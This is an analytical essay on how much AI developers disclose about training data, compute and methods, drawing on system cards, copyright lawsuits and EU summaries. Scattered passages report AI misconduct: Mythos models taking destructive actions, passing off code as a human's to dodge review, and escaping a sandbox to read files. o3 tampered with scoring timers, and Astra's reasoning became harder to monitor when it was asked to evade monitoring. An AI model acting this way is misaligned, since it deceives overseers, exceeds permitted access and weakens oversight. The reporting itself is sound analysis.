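Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 3 didn't discuss training data, as The Decoder noted. The model's 42-page card named the main software used in training and listed Amazon and Google as the suppliers of the computers, but it didn't give the type or number of chips or how long training took. The Claude 4 card had 120 pages. In a short passage on its carbon footprint, Anthropic wrote that outside experts analysed the footprint every year, but it didn't give the result.

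The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, as thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted. In the section on training data and process, Anthropic used about 185 words, fewer than in the Claude 3 card:

- 45 on the kinds of data and how Anthropic cleaned them
- 86 on the behaviour of its web crawler
- 29 on post-training
- 25 on languages and the fact that the model produces only text

Much of this wording dates from Claude 3, when Anthropic began describing a "proprietary" combination of data and several methods of cleaning it, "including deduplication and classification". That phrase doesn't specify what the classifiers remove, which could be spam, pornography or instructions for making weapons. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 card's passage on the crawler, which says that it follows "industry-standard practices" on robots.txt, doesn't access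 pages that require a password or a CAPTCHA, and lets website owners see that it has visited. The Fable 5 version is nearly identical but adds the crawler's name, ClaudeBot, which helps owners who want to write a rule to block it.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic restored the cut-off date and changed "substantial" post-training to "rigorous". The training section is about 195 words long, in a card of at least 210 pages. Even thezvi, who reviews these cards at great length, skipped the introduction to the Opus 5 card because it was unchanged "as usual".

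The statements about user data did change. In the Claude 3 card, Anthropic said it hadn't trained the models on anything users or customers typed or received. For Claude 4, its list of training data included data from users who had opted in. In August 2025 it began asking people with consumer accounts whether it could train on their chats, with permission turned on by default. The Fable 5 training section doesn't mention users.

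On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists "user data" for Opus 5.5 without specifying which data. For Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, it says this data "may" include feedback, bug reports and whatever users have explicitly permitted. For Haiku 5.5, it lists the same things without the "may". The three models might have had different training data, or different people might have described the same data differently.

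Anthropic also changed how it describes synthetic data. Until Claude 4, it listed data generated internally. For Fable 5, it lists data "generated by other models", which could mean older Claude models, models from other companies or both. The distinction matters to competitors because a company can copy some of a rival model's abilities by training on its output. Anthropic takes measures to stop others from doing this with Fable 5.

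The Hub has a field for "Model architecture and training methodology". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote there that it had pretrained the model on "large, diverse datasets" and then post-trained it to follow the values in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The entry contains nothing about architecture.

### The fear of speeding up other developers

Anthropic gave a reason for its secrecy in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, but not in the system cards. It wrote that it generally doesn't publish its research on making AI systems better at any sort of task, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only after the gap between the model and what the public could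 already use had narrowed.

OpenAI expressed a similar worry in the GPT-4 System Card, but there is better evidence that Anthropic gave up business because of it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won a market that Anthropic might have entered first. A company makes no such sacrifice when it keeps a parameter count secret.

But this evidence is now old. In March 2024 Anthropic wrote in *The Claude 3 Model Family* that its family of three models sets "a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding". Anthropic has since released one leading model after another. Each release pressures competitors to catch up, regardless of what its system card leaves out.

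In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic repeated the worry that it might help other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It therefore added classifiers to detect requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with pretraining pipelines, distributed training or chip design. According to Simula, the safeguard at first reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without an explicit notice to users. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a new version of the safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model.

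These safeguards also protect Anthropic's business. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in the same card. thezvi interprets them as a way to keep rivals from using the model for advanced machine learning that could help train frontier models.

Anthropic partly answers this in the card, arguing that a ban without enforcement would mostly help the developers most willing to break its terms, and that the classifiers don't affect the vast majority of AI research. This explains why Anthropic enforces the ban, but an equally strict company with no interest in safety could make the same argument. Anthropic gave better evidence that safety matters to it by publishing its RLHF and Constitutional AI methods in detail, even though competitors could use both to make their chatbots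 more pleasant to use.

But the essay's argument doesn't cover everything the cards omit. As with GPT-4, it is a better reason to withhold the architecture or the optimiser settings than to withhold a rounded compute figure. It is weakest for the name of a book collection, because any laboratory looking for books already knows the large collections. Anthropic omits those names too, and the training sections for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 give no reason for any of these omissions. The closest they come is the word "proprietary", which describes ownership.

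### The books in Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco for copying their books. The public learned more about Anthropic's book data from Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in the case than from Claude's system cards.

According to the ruling, Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, in early 2021. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". It bought millions of printed books, many of them used, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in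 a central library, from which it selected sets of books to train its models.

The cards contain nothing comparable. The Claude 2 card refers to publicly available information and licensed datasets. "Publicly available" could literally include a pirate library, but few readers would have guessed that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from one. Anthropic's assurances about its crawler in later cards don't help either, because a crawler can avoid every password-protected page while an employee downloads a whole library by other means. The longest part of the Fable 5 training section is about crawling, the data collection method that caused Anthropic the least trouble in this case.

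The "internet books" in Anthropic's 2021 paper made up about a third of the natural-language data. According to the ruling, Anthropic downloaded Books3 and the Library Genesis files in the year the paper appeared, so it is plausible that some of the books came from there, though the dates alone don't prove it. Readers also can't tell from the ruling which books went into which version of Claude.

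Alsup ruled that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, covered training on the books and scanning the printed copies Anthropic had bought, but not building a permanent library from pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement avoided a trial that might have revealed more about the data.

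So Anthropic had an obvious legal motive for silence, as well as the fear of helping other developers. In January 2026, the Washington Post reported on newly unsealed documents about the book-scanning project. In one of them, an internal plan, Anthropic said it didn't want people to know it was working on this. It may have been concerned about rivals copying the idea, about authors, or about bad publicity for destroying books. None of these concerns is about disclosure making AI more dangerous.

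### How much the longer cards tell the public

Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that most people have little use for the number of layers in a model. They want to know whether it will help someone build a weapon, deceive its users or damage their files. The contents list of the Fable 5 card shows how Anthropic divided its pages:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Training data and process | Less than 1 |
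| Catastrophic risks, including weapons and autonomous AI research | 42 |
| Cyberattacks and defences against them | 12 |
| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 11 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 119 |
| The model's possible welfare | 34 |
| Capabilities | 56 |

Many of these pages contain results that don't flatter the company, including behavior that nobody could have predicted from a parameter count. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that analyses of its internals indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. In one example, the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a weakness in an outside tester's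 sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

Simula compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic gave more information than the other two about contamination and comparisons with competitors' models, but had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. Several of the strongest results depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use, so outsiders couldn't reproduce them.

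Length can also make an important result easier to miss. In tests reported in the card, the British government's AI institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. According to Simula, Anthropic quietly placed such setbacks beneath a reassuring headline. A long card can also omit results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic several times described a test it had learned a lot from and then withheld the outcome.

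Some facts about training appear deeper in the cards. The Fable 5.1 card has a seven-page "Training data review" that covers cheating and lying during reinforcement learning, as well as signs that the model knew it was being graded. These pages are probably more useful to a safety researcher than the optimiser settings would be. According to thezvi, Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, which helps explain why the model is less dangerous in that area than Mythos 5.

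Another such fact was wrong at first. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Outsiders could hardly have found the mistake themselves, but Anthropic later corrected it. The company had mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a new selection from both. The published scores came from a separate set that it hadn't trained on, so the error didn't invalidate them.

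The detailed test results are valuable, but they don't justify saying so little about training. Anthropic could name its main data sources in another half page without removing any safety results. It could also say how much of the text is in each language, as it partly did for Claude 2. A Swahili speaker can find several pages of multilingual test scores in the Fable 5 card, but the training section says only one thing about languages, that "output quality varies by language".

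## OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model from the same year, solved 12 per cent. Reasoning models like o1 go through an additional stage of training, and the amount of computation they use varies greatly from question to question. A full account of one therefore needs facts beyond the ten. OpenAI was already publishing few of the ten, and it has published hardly any of the additional facts.

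### Four more facts

The additional stage is reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts at a set of tasks. Readers would want to know which tasks the developer used, because practice on competition mathematics may do little to improve answers to legal questions. Without a list, nobody outside the company can check whether the tasks included test questions.

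Readers would also want to know the reward design, which is the rule for scoring attempts. A developer might give a point for a correct final answer, deduct points for excessive length, or add points for following safety rules. Models learn whatever earns points, including tricks the developer never intended. METR, a research nonprofit, asked o3 (the successor to o1) to make a program run faster. OpenAI (2025) reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by interfering with the timer. A description of o3's rewards might help explain where it learned to do this.

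The other two facts are the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer. Microsoft published enough about its Phi-4-reasoning model for outsiders to estimate the first, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives the calculation. Training took 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, and a chart suggests an average of about 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000, or about 460 million tokens. With 14 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes roughly two more operations per parameter for each token, so the true figure may be a third higher.

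Compute per answer depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it writes. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, it uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would for the answer alone. A test score is hard to interpret if the developer doesn't report how many reasoning tokens the model was allowed.

### Two charts without numbers

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, has two charts showing how often o1 solved an AIME problem in a single attempt. Accuracy rises with the compute used for training in one chart and with the compute used for answering in the other. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute, but neither axis has any numbers.

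Readers can learn even less from these charts than from the ones in the GPT-4 report, which gave compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. If OpenAI had used k times as much compute for every point, all the points would move right by log k. Without numbers on the compute axis, the chart would look the same whether o1's reinforcement learning had taken 10^22 FLOP or 10^25.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis can also make results look better than they are. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points, for example, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes a thousand times as much compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares o1's results with those of a much cruder method, running ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best attempt. That method also produced nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent. Forethought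 guessed that o1 was more efficient, because it had taken so long to develop, but couldn't confirm this from OpenAI's charts.

OpenAI did publish some relative figures for the compute o1 used to answer problems. The score of 74 per cent came from one attempt per problem. When o1 made 64 attempts and OpenAI took the most common answer, the score rose to 83 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, ranked by a scoring function that OpenAI had trained, it reached 93 per cent. So using 64 times the compute added 9 points, and a further increase of about 16 times added another 10, though the scoring function probably contributed to the second gain. OpenAI didn't publish the average number of tokens in an attempt, so readers can't convert these multiples into amounts of compute.

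OpenAI (2025) wrote in o3's launch post that it had added "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Epoch AI interprets "training compute" as compute for the reinforcement learning stage alone. In a chart from o3's announcement, the first version of o1 used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored around 25 per cent on AIME, which would be unlikely if the compute axis included pretraining. OpenAI's presenters didn't explain the axis, and because OpenAI hadn't published o1's compute, readers couldn't convert the tenfold increase into an amount.

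Epoch AI looked for a starting figure in other developers' models. It estimates that reinforcement learning took 4 × 10^19 FLOP for Phi-4-reasoning, about 10^23 for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and 6 × 10^23 for DeepSeek-R1. The highest estimate is 15,000 times the lowest, yet all three models do well on tests, so high scores are little help in estimating how much compute o1 needed.

Another chart of o3's results, with a labelled cost axis, plots scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, against the cost per task. The best o3 result was 88 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for o1, but OpenAI had tuned o3 for the puzzles. Forethought also noted that this version of o3 had used over 1,000 times as much compute per task as the cheapest o1 setting. It cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person could solve for $3. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from spending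 more on each answer, which readers could see only because the chart included the costs.

### Hiding the chain of thought

OpenAI decided to show users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought and keep the original text hidden. API customers pay for the hidden tokens too. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this frustrating.

OpenAI explained its decision to hide the chain of thought more fully than its silence about compute. It wanted to read the chain of thought for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model expresses its thoughts freely, so OpenAI said it couldn't train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. A model trained that way might learn not to write down anything suspicious. But without such training, the chain of thought may contain things that OpenAI doesn't want users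 to see, so it kept the text hidden.

This safety argument is coherent, but it wasn't the only reason OpenAI gave. The factors it had weighed included "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", though it didn't explain what the competitive advantage was. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the text had disadvantages and said it had trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer.

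### The shrinking description of the data

OpenAI's system cards from this period each contain a short description of the training data. The table shows the kinds of sources they mention.

| Model and date of its card | Sources mentioned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Public datasets and web crawls; partners, including Shutterstock |
| o1 (2024) | Public data, including scientific literature; partners' data, including paywalled content; datasets made at OpenAI |
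| o3-mini (January 2025) | Public data; datasets made at OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Public data; partners' data; datasets made at OpenAI |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No system card |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Public internet; partners; users, human trainers and researchers |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Much the same as for o3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None |

The GPT-4o card gives a cut-off date of October 2023 for the pretraining data and names one partner, the photo agency Shutterstock. OpenAI says in the card that it relied mostly on safety measures after pretraining because filtering the data can't deal with harms that depend on the context of a conversation. It still used classifiers to remove some harmful material from the data.

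The o1 card contains slightly more about training data than later cards. OpenAI wrote that the public data included web pages, open-source datasets and scientific literature, and that its partners had supplied paywalled content and specialised archives. It didn't name the partners or say how much of the data came from each source. It also didn't list the problems it used to train o1 to reason, which would have been the most useful new information about the model's data.

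OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published four months after o1, left the partners out of its description of the training data. Either o3-mini used no data from them, or OpenAI omitted them because it was summarising. With o3, OpenAI stopped mentioning datasets made in-house but added information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". ChatGPT users had been able to opt out of having their conversations used for training since 2023, so OpenAI was probably using some conversations before these cards mentioned users. OpenAI may therefore have rewritten the description without changing the data.

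GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were not reasoning models. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet but didn't publish its size. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 to API customers without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* cited the missing card as a sign that companies were becoming less open. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

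That reason makes some sense if a card is meant to report new dangers. But OpenAI no longer published technical reports on such models, so without a card it had no regular document for describing the training. OpenAI could be exact about the technical details that customers need. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) cite a model page for GPT-4.1 that gives its context window as 1,047,576 tokens and its longest output as 32,768. They found that OpenAI shared less detail about newer models for research purposes, even as people used them for more kinds of work.

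### One point out of 29

In December 2025, Stanford CRFM published its assessment of how much OpenAI had disclosed about o3. The assessment's first 29 indicators cover training data, compute and related matters such as energy, and OpenAI scored on only one of them.

Stanford CRFM quoted the o3 card's sentence about "diverse datasets" but gave it zero for data acquisition methods, because it didn't make clear exactly which were used. The index distinguishes between crawling websites, licensing data, collecting it from the developer's own products, paying people to write it and generating it with models. OpenAI's phrase about what users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate" could cover several of these. A reader can't tell whether it means private conversations with ChatGPT, ratings of answers, solutions by hired mathematicians, or all three.

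Stanford CRFM gave o3 a zero on every item in the section on compute. It found no figure for the compute used in the final training run or for the total including experiments, and nothing on how long training took, what hardware OpenAI used or who supplied the computers. For GPT-4, OpenAI had named the cloud provider and stated that it was withholding the rest. For o3, it left out all these details without saying that it was withholding them, and Stanford CRFM could only write "No information provided".

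OpenAI earned its one point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. Stanford CRFM found this in an OpenAI article about frontier risk, not in the system card. As with ClaudeBot, the name helps publishers but is of little use to rivals, and OpenAI could hardly keep it secret because websites need it to block the crawler.

### gpt-oss and GPT-5, two days apart

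OpenAI published some of the missing figures on 5 August 2025, when it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to their model card, the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. Each of its 36 layers has 128 experts and sends each token to four of them. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, almost ten times as many as the smaller model needed.

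OpenAI couldn't have hidden the size of open-weight models, but it chose to publish the training hours. Epoch AI usually assumes that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and sustains 30 per cent of that. At this speed, 2.1 million hours comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Google used for PaLM. Renting the chips at $2 an hour, which Epoch AI gives as a typical cloud price, would have cost about $4.2 million.

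The card is much vaguer about the data. OpenAI described it as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, but didn't name the sources. With 5.1 billion parameters in use, the estimated compute would imply about 74 trillion tokens under the 6ND rule. That is surprisingly high, so the chips probably ran well below the assumed speed, or the hours included more than pretraining. Outsiders can make this estimate for gpt-oss because OpenAI published both the size and the hours.

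OpenAI also left the chain of thought of both models readable. It said it hadn't trained the chain of thought to look acceptable, and advised developers to filter it before showing it to users. This weakens the case for hiding o1's reasoning, because a company can avoid such training to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring and still let researchers and developers read it.

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5 without publishing its parameter count or training hours. The system card had almost the same sentence about "diverse datasets" as o3's, and Willison remarked that it was vague about the training data "as usual". GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, so a single parameter count wouldn't have described it. OpenAI did say that it trained the router on signals such as when users switched models. Afridi and colleagues point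 out that readers can no longer easily separate the model from the product around it, which makes comparisons with GPT-3 or GPT-4 harder.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model, but the exact amounts are uncertain. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing approximate training compute figures for both models. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 broke a long trend, and forecasters who expect each new model to need more compute than the last had to reconsider in 2025.

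### GPT-6 Astra's card and its other document

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one 23-word sentence, compared with 105 words in the o3 card. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It removed the list of source types and the reference to filtering out sexual content involving minors. It kept the paragraph on how its models learn to reason, with only a few words changed from the o3 card.

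In the card's summary, OpenAI wrote that it had improved Astra's alignment at every stage, from "the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". The training section doesn't mention these changes, though safety researchers would want to know what they were because other developers could try them too.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has result tables with 40 rows, mostly comparing Astra with other models, but gives no parameter count, token count or training compute. For each test, OpenAI reports the best score at any level of effort, so readers can't tell from the tables how much compute a score required. For one test of computer use, the post does give a time per task, roughly 40 minutes, down from 75 for the previous model. This helps customers, but readers would need to know the model's size and hardware to convert minutes into compute.

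Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If those chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 30 per cent of full speed, in about eight days they could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4's entire training. But readers can't work out Astra's total compute without knowing the type of chip and the length of the run.

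OpenAI described the data more fully in a document that EU law requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has seven pages and is dated the day before the release. It contains several facts that the system card omits:

- OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.
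- The text includes Common Crawl, the only public dataset OpenAI names.
- OpenAI may use people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, depending on their settings.
- GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 wrote some of the training data, as did specialised models, some of them from other companies.
- Experienced professionals created examples of office work and similar tasks.
- OpenAI collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release.

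Readers also learn that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, which the card's training section doesn't specify. But the form gives amounts only as ranges, and the highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion" tokens. Even Google's small Gemma 3, trained on 14 trillion tokens, would be in that range. Stanford CRFM asks for the amount to one significant figure, which a range with no upper limit doesn't provide.

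The ranges reveal little about how much the training data changed between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video for that earlier model, and the summary for Astra lists more than 1 million. The amount might have grown by a few per cent or a hundredfold.

OpenAI answered some of the form's more specific questions only in general terms. When asked for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, it listed only categories, such as academic repositories, legal resources and community sites. It said the crawled data went back to about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so some of it presumably came from someone else's crawl. On commercial licences, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and said its partnerships may include access to private archives.

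### Competition, copying and safety

OpenAI had a good commercial reason to hide the raw chain of thought, because other developers could train their own models on it. Epoch AI noted that Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, and that NVIDIA trained Llama-Nemotron on data from DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4-reasoning then needed less than a ten-thousandth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, but a rival could save money in the same way. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

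Hiding the raw text makes this kind of copying harder, though a rival can still collect answers and summaries. But the risk of copying doesn't explain the missing numbers, because knowing how much compute o1 needed wouldn't help anyone extract its answers. That figure would help a competitor decide how much to spend on its own reinforcement learning, and a description of the tasks and rewards would help it spend the money well. OpenAI published the general finding that more compute improves reasoning, which also advertised o1, but withheld most of what a rival would need to act on it.

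The safety argument is strongest for monitoring, because OpenAI does use the chain of thought for this purpose. It monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, checking the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI also reported that in tests where it asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than the previous model's. Publishing this unflattering result is evidence that the company takes monitoring seriously. But outside researchers would need access to the raw text to study the problem in Astra itself, and the gpt-oss release shows that OpenAI doesn't always consider such access too dangerous.

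Safety is a weaker explanation for what the cards leave out about training. In the o3 card, OpenAI concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached its "High" danger level in any of the three areas it tracks, yet it published no size, compute or data mixture for either model. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking, so OpenAI may have good reason to keep its training on security tasks secret. But safety can't be why it cut the list of data sources from Astra's card, because it published a longer list in the EU summary. OpenAI may have thought one list was enough, though the card's training section doesn't refer readers to the summary.

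OpenAI published the training hours for the gpt-oss models, which it gave away, but not for GPT-5, which it sold. This difference fits a competitive motive better than concern about risk, for the same reasons as Google's openness about Gemma. GPT-5's details might also have been riskier to publish, but OpenAI has never said whether the risk or their value to competitors mattered more.

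## Llama and DeepSeek published the method but less about the data

Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the Chinese company DeepSeek became known for giving away their best language models. Anyone who downloads the files can see a model's size and architecture, so a developer gains nothing by leaving these out of its report. But the files don't contain the training text, the training settings or the number of chip-hours used, so the developer can still keep those secret. Meta and DeepSeek published most of the facts that would help another laboratory train a similar model, but they became much less willing to name the texts they had used.

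### The first LLaMA report named its sources

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, less than three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, described four models with 6.7 billion to 65.2 billion parameters. They gave the layers, widths, step sizes and batch sizes, and reported that the largest model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 NVIDIA A100 chips. They also published this account of the training data:

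| Source | Share of training | Epochs | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 1.10 | 3.3 terabytes |
| C4 (filtered Common Crawl) | 15% | 1.06 | 783 gigabytes |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 gigabytes |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 gigabytes |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 gigabytes |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 gigabytes |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 2% | 1.03 | 78 gigabytes |

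Meta was proud of this openness. In their introduction, Touvron and colleagues complained that most existing models relied on data that was private or undocumented, and gave "Books – 2TB" and "Social media conversations" as examples. The second is a row in the data table for Google's PaLM. Meta's own table also had a row for books, but the text explained that they came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain works, and Books3, part of a public collection of training text called the Pile. Given 1.4 trillion training tokens in all, the table's figures for the books' share of training and number of epochs imply about 28 billion tokens of books, which the model went through a little more than twice.

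Other researchers used Meta's description to rebuild the LLaMA dataset. *RedPajama* (2024) collected the same seven kinds of data and followed Meta's cleaning steps. Meta had used a classifier to keep web pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites, but hadn't published the cut-off score. *RedPajama* used a cut-off of 0.25, which left about as much Common Crawl text as Meta had. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on another public dataset, summarizes LLaMA's sources, filters and mixture from a single section of Meta's report.

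Outsiders can also learn a little about the data from the tokenizer, one of the downloaded files. This program splits text into tokens, and a developer builds it from the letter combinations that are most common in a sample of text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the tokenizer to estimate what kinds of text were in the sample. For LLaMA, the estimate was 23.1 per cent books, five times the share in Meta's table. The researchers suspected that Meta had built the tokenizer from a different mixture with more books, so the result doesn't show that the table was wrong. Because the two mixtures can differ, the files are a poor substitute for a developer's own account.

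### Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) replaced the list of seven sources with the phrase "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta said that the mix contained no data from its own products, that it had tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information, and that it had used the most factual sources more often. It didn't name those sources or give any shares. Five months earlier, Meta had criticised other developers for this kind of description.

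Meta remained open about almost everything else. Touvron and colleagues published the optimiser settings for Llama 2, explained the post-training at length, and reported the chip-hours and estimated carbon emissions for each model size. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens and took 1.7 million A100 chip-hours. By the 6ND rule, its training compute was 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

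A year later Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives that model's training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and its training text as 15.6 trillion tokens. These figures agree with the parameter count under the 6ND rule. Meta also reported that it used up to 16,000 H100 chips and that the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. The model card adds that training took about 30.8 million chip-hours. Readers can calculate from these figures that the chips ran at about a third of their theoretical speed.

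Meta described its filtering of the Llama 3.1 data in more detail than OpenAI had for GPT-3. It removed duplicates by web address, then by document, then by line, deleting any line that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. Manual checks showed that deleting these lines also removed some good text, but the models' scores improved. Meta then used Llama 2 to label whether sample pages met its standards, and trained a smaller, faster classifier on those labels. It chose the mixture of data by training small models on several candidate mixtures and predicting how a large model would do on each. The final mixture was about 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages.

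These shares classify the text by subject. The report's data section gives its origin only as "a variety of data sources", mostly the web. Readers can't tell whether Meta used Books3 again, another book collection or no books at all. They could learn more about the books Meta used from one row of the 2023 table than from the whole description of the Llama 3.1 data.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card but no technical report. The table compares the largest model Meta released in each generation.

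| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | What Meta disclosed about data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | About 1 million (A100), from the 21 days | Seven named sources with shares |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 1.7 million (A100) | "Publicly available sources" |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.8 million (H100) | Shares by subject; detailed filtering |
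| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion used per token | About 22 trillion | 2.4 million (H100) | Public and licensed data; Meta's own products |

On the Llama 4 model card, Meta listed Facebook and Instagram as data sources, along with people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Rivals can't easily collect this data, and authors can't use it to prove that Meta copied their books. Meta didn't give the data mixture or describe the filtering in detail on the card, so it had stopped publishing what was, in the Llama 3.1 report, the part of its method most useful to other laboratories.

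In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a new series. Meta didn't offer its parameters for download, so outsiders couldn't check its size as they could with Llama.

### Kadrey v. Meta

On 7 July 2023, eleven days before the release of Llama 2, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco. The lawyers suing OpenAI had needed to estimate where the books came from, but the lawyers in this case could cite Meta's own table and its reference to Books3. They also cited the paper on the Pile, which says that Books3 came from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books.

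The Pile later went offline after criticism for including copyrighted works, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). As in Anthropic's Claude 2 card, "publicly available" didn't mean that the authors had given permission.

The suit against Meta came too late to have shaped much of the Llama 2 report. But authors had already sued OpenAI, so Meta's lawyers had reason to worry. The timing fits a legal motive but doesn't prove one.

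Internal messages that the court unsealed in early 2025 are better evidence. In an email about Llama 3, a Meta product manager wrote that the company had approved using Library Genesis, the pirate library Anthropic had also used, after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. As precautions, Meta would remove files clearly marked as pirated and would not disclose that it had trained on the collection. The documents also contain a warning that press reports about pirated data could weaken Meta's position with regulators.

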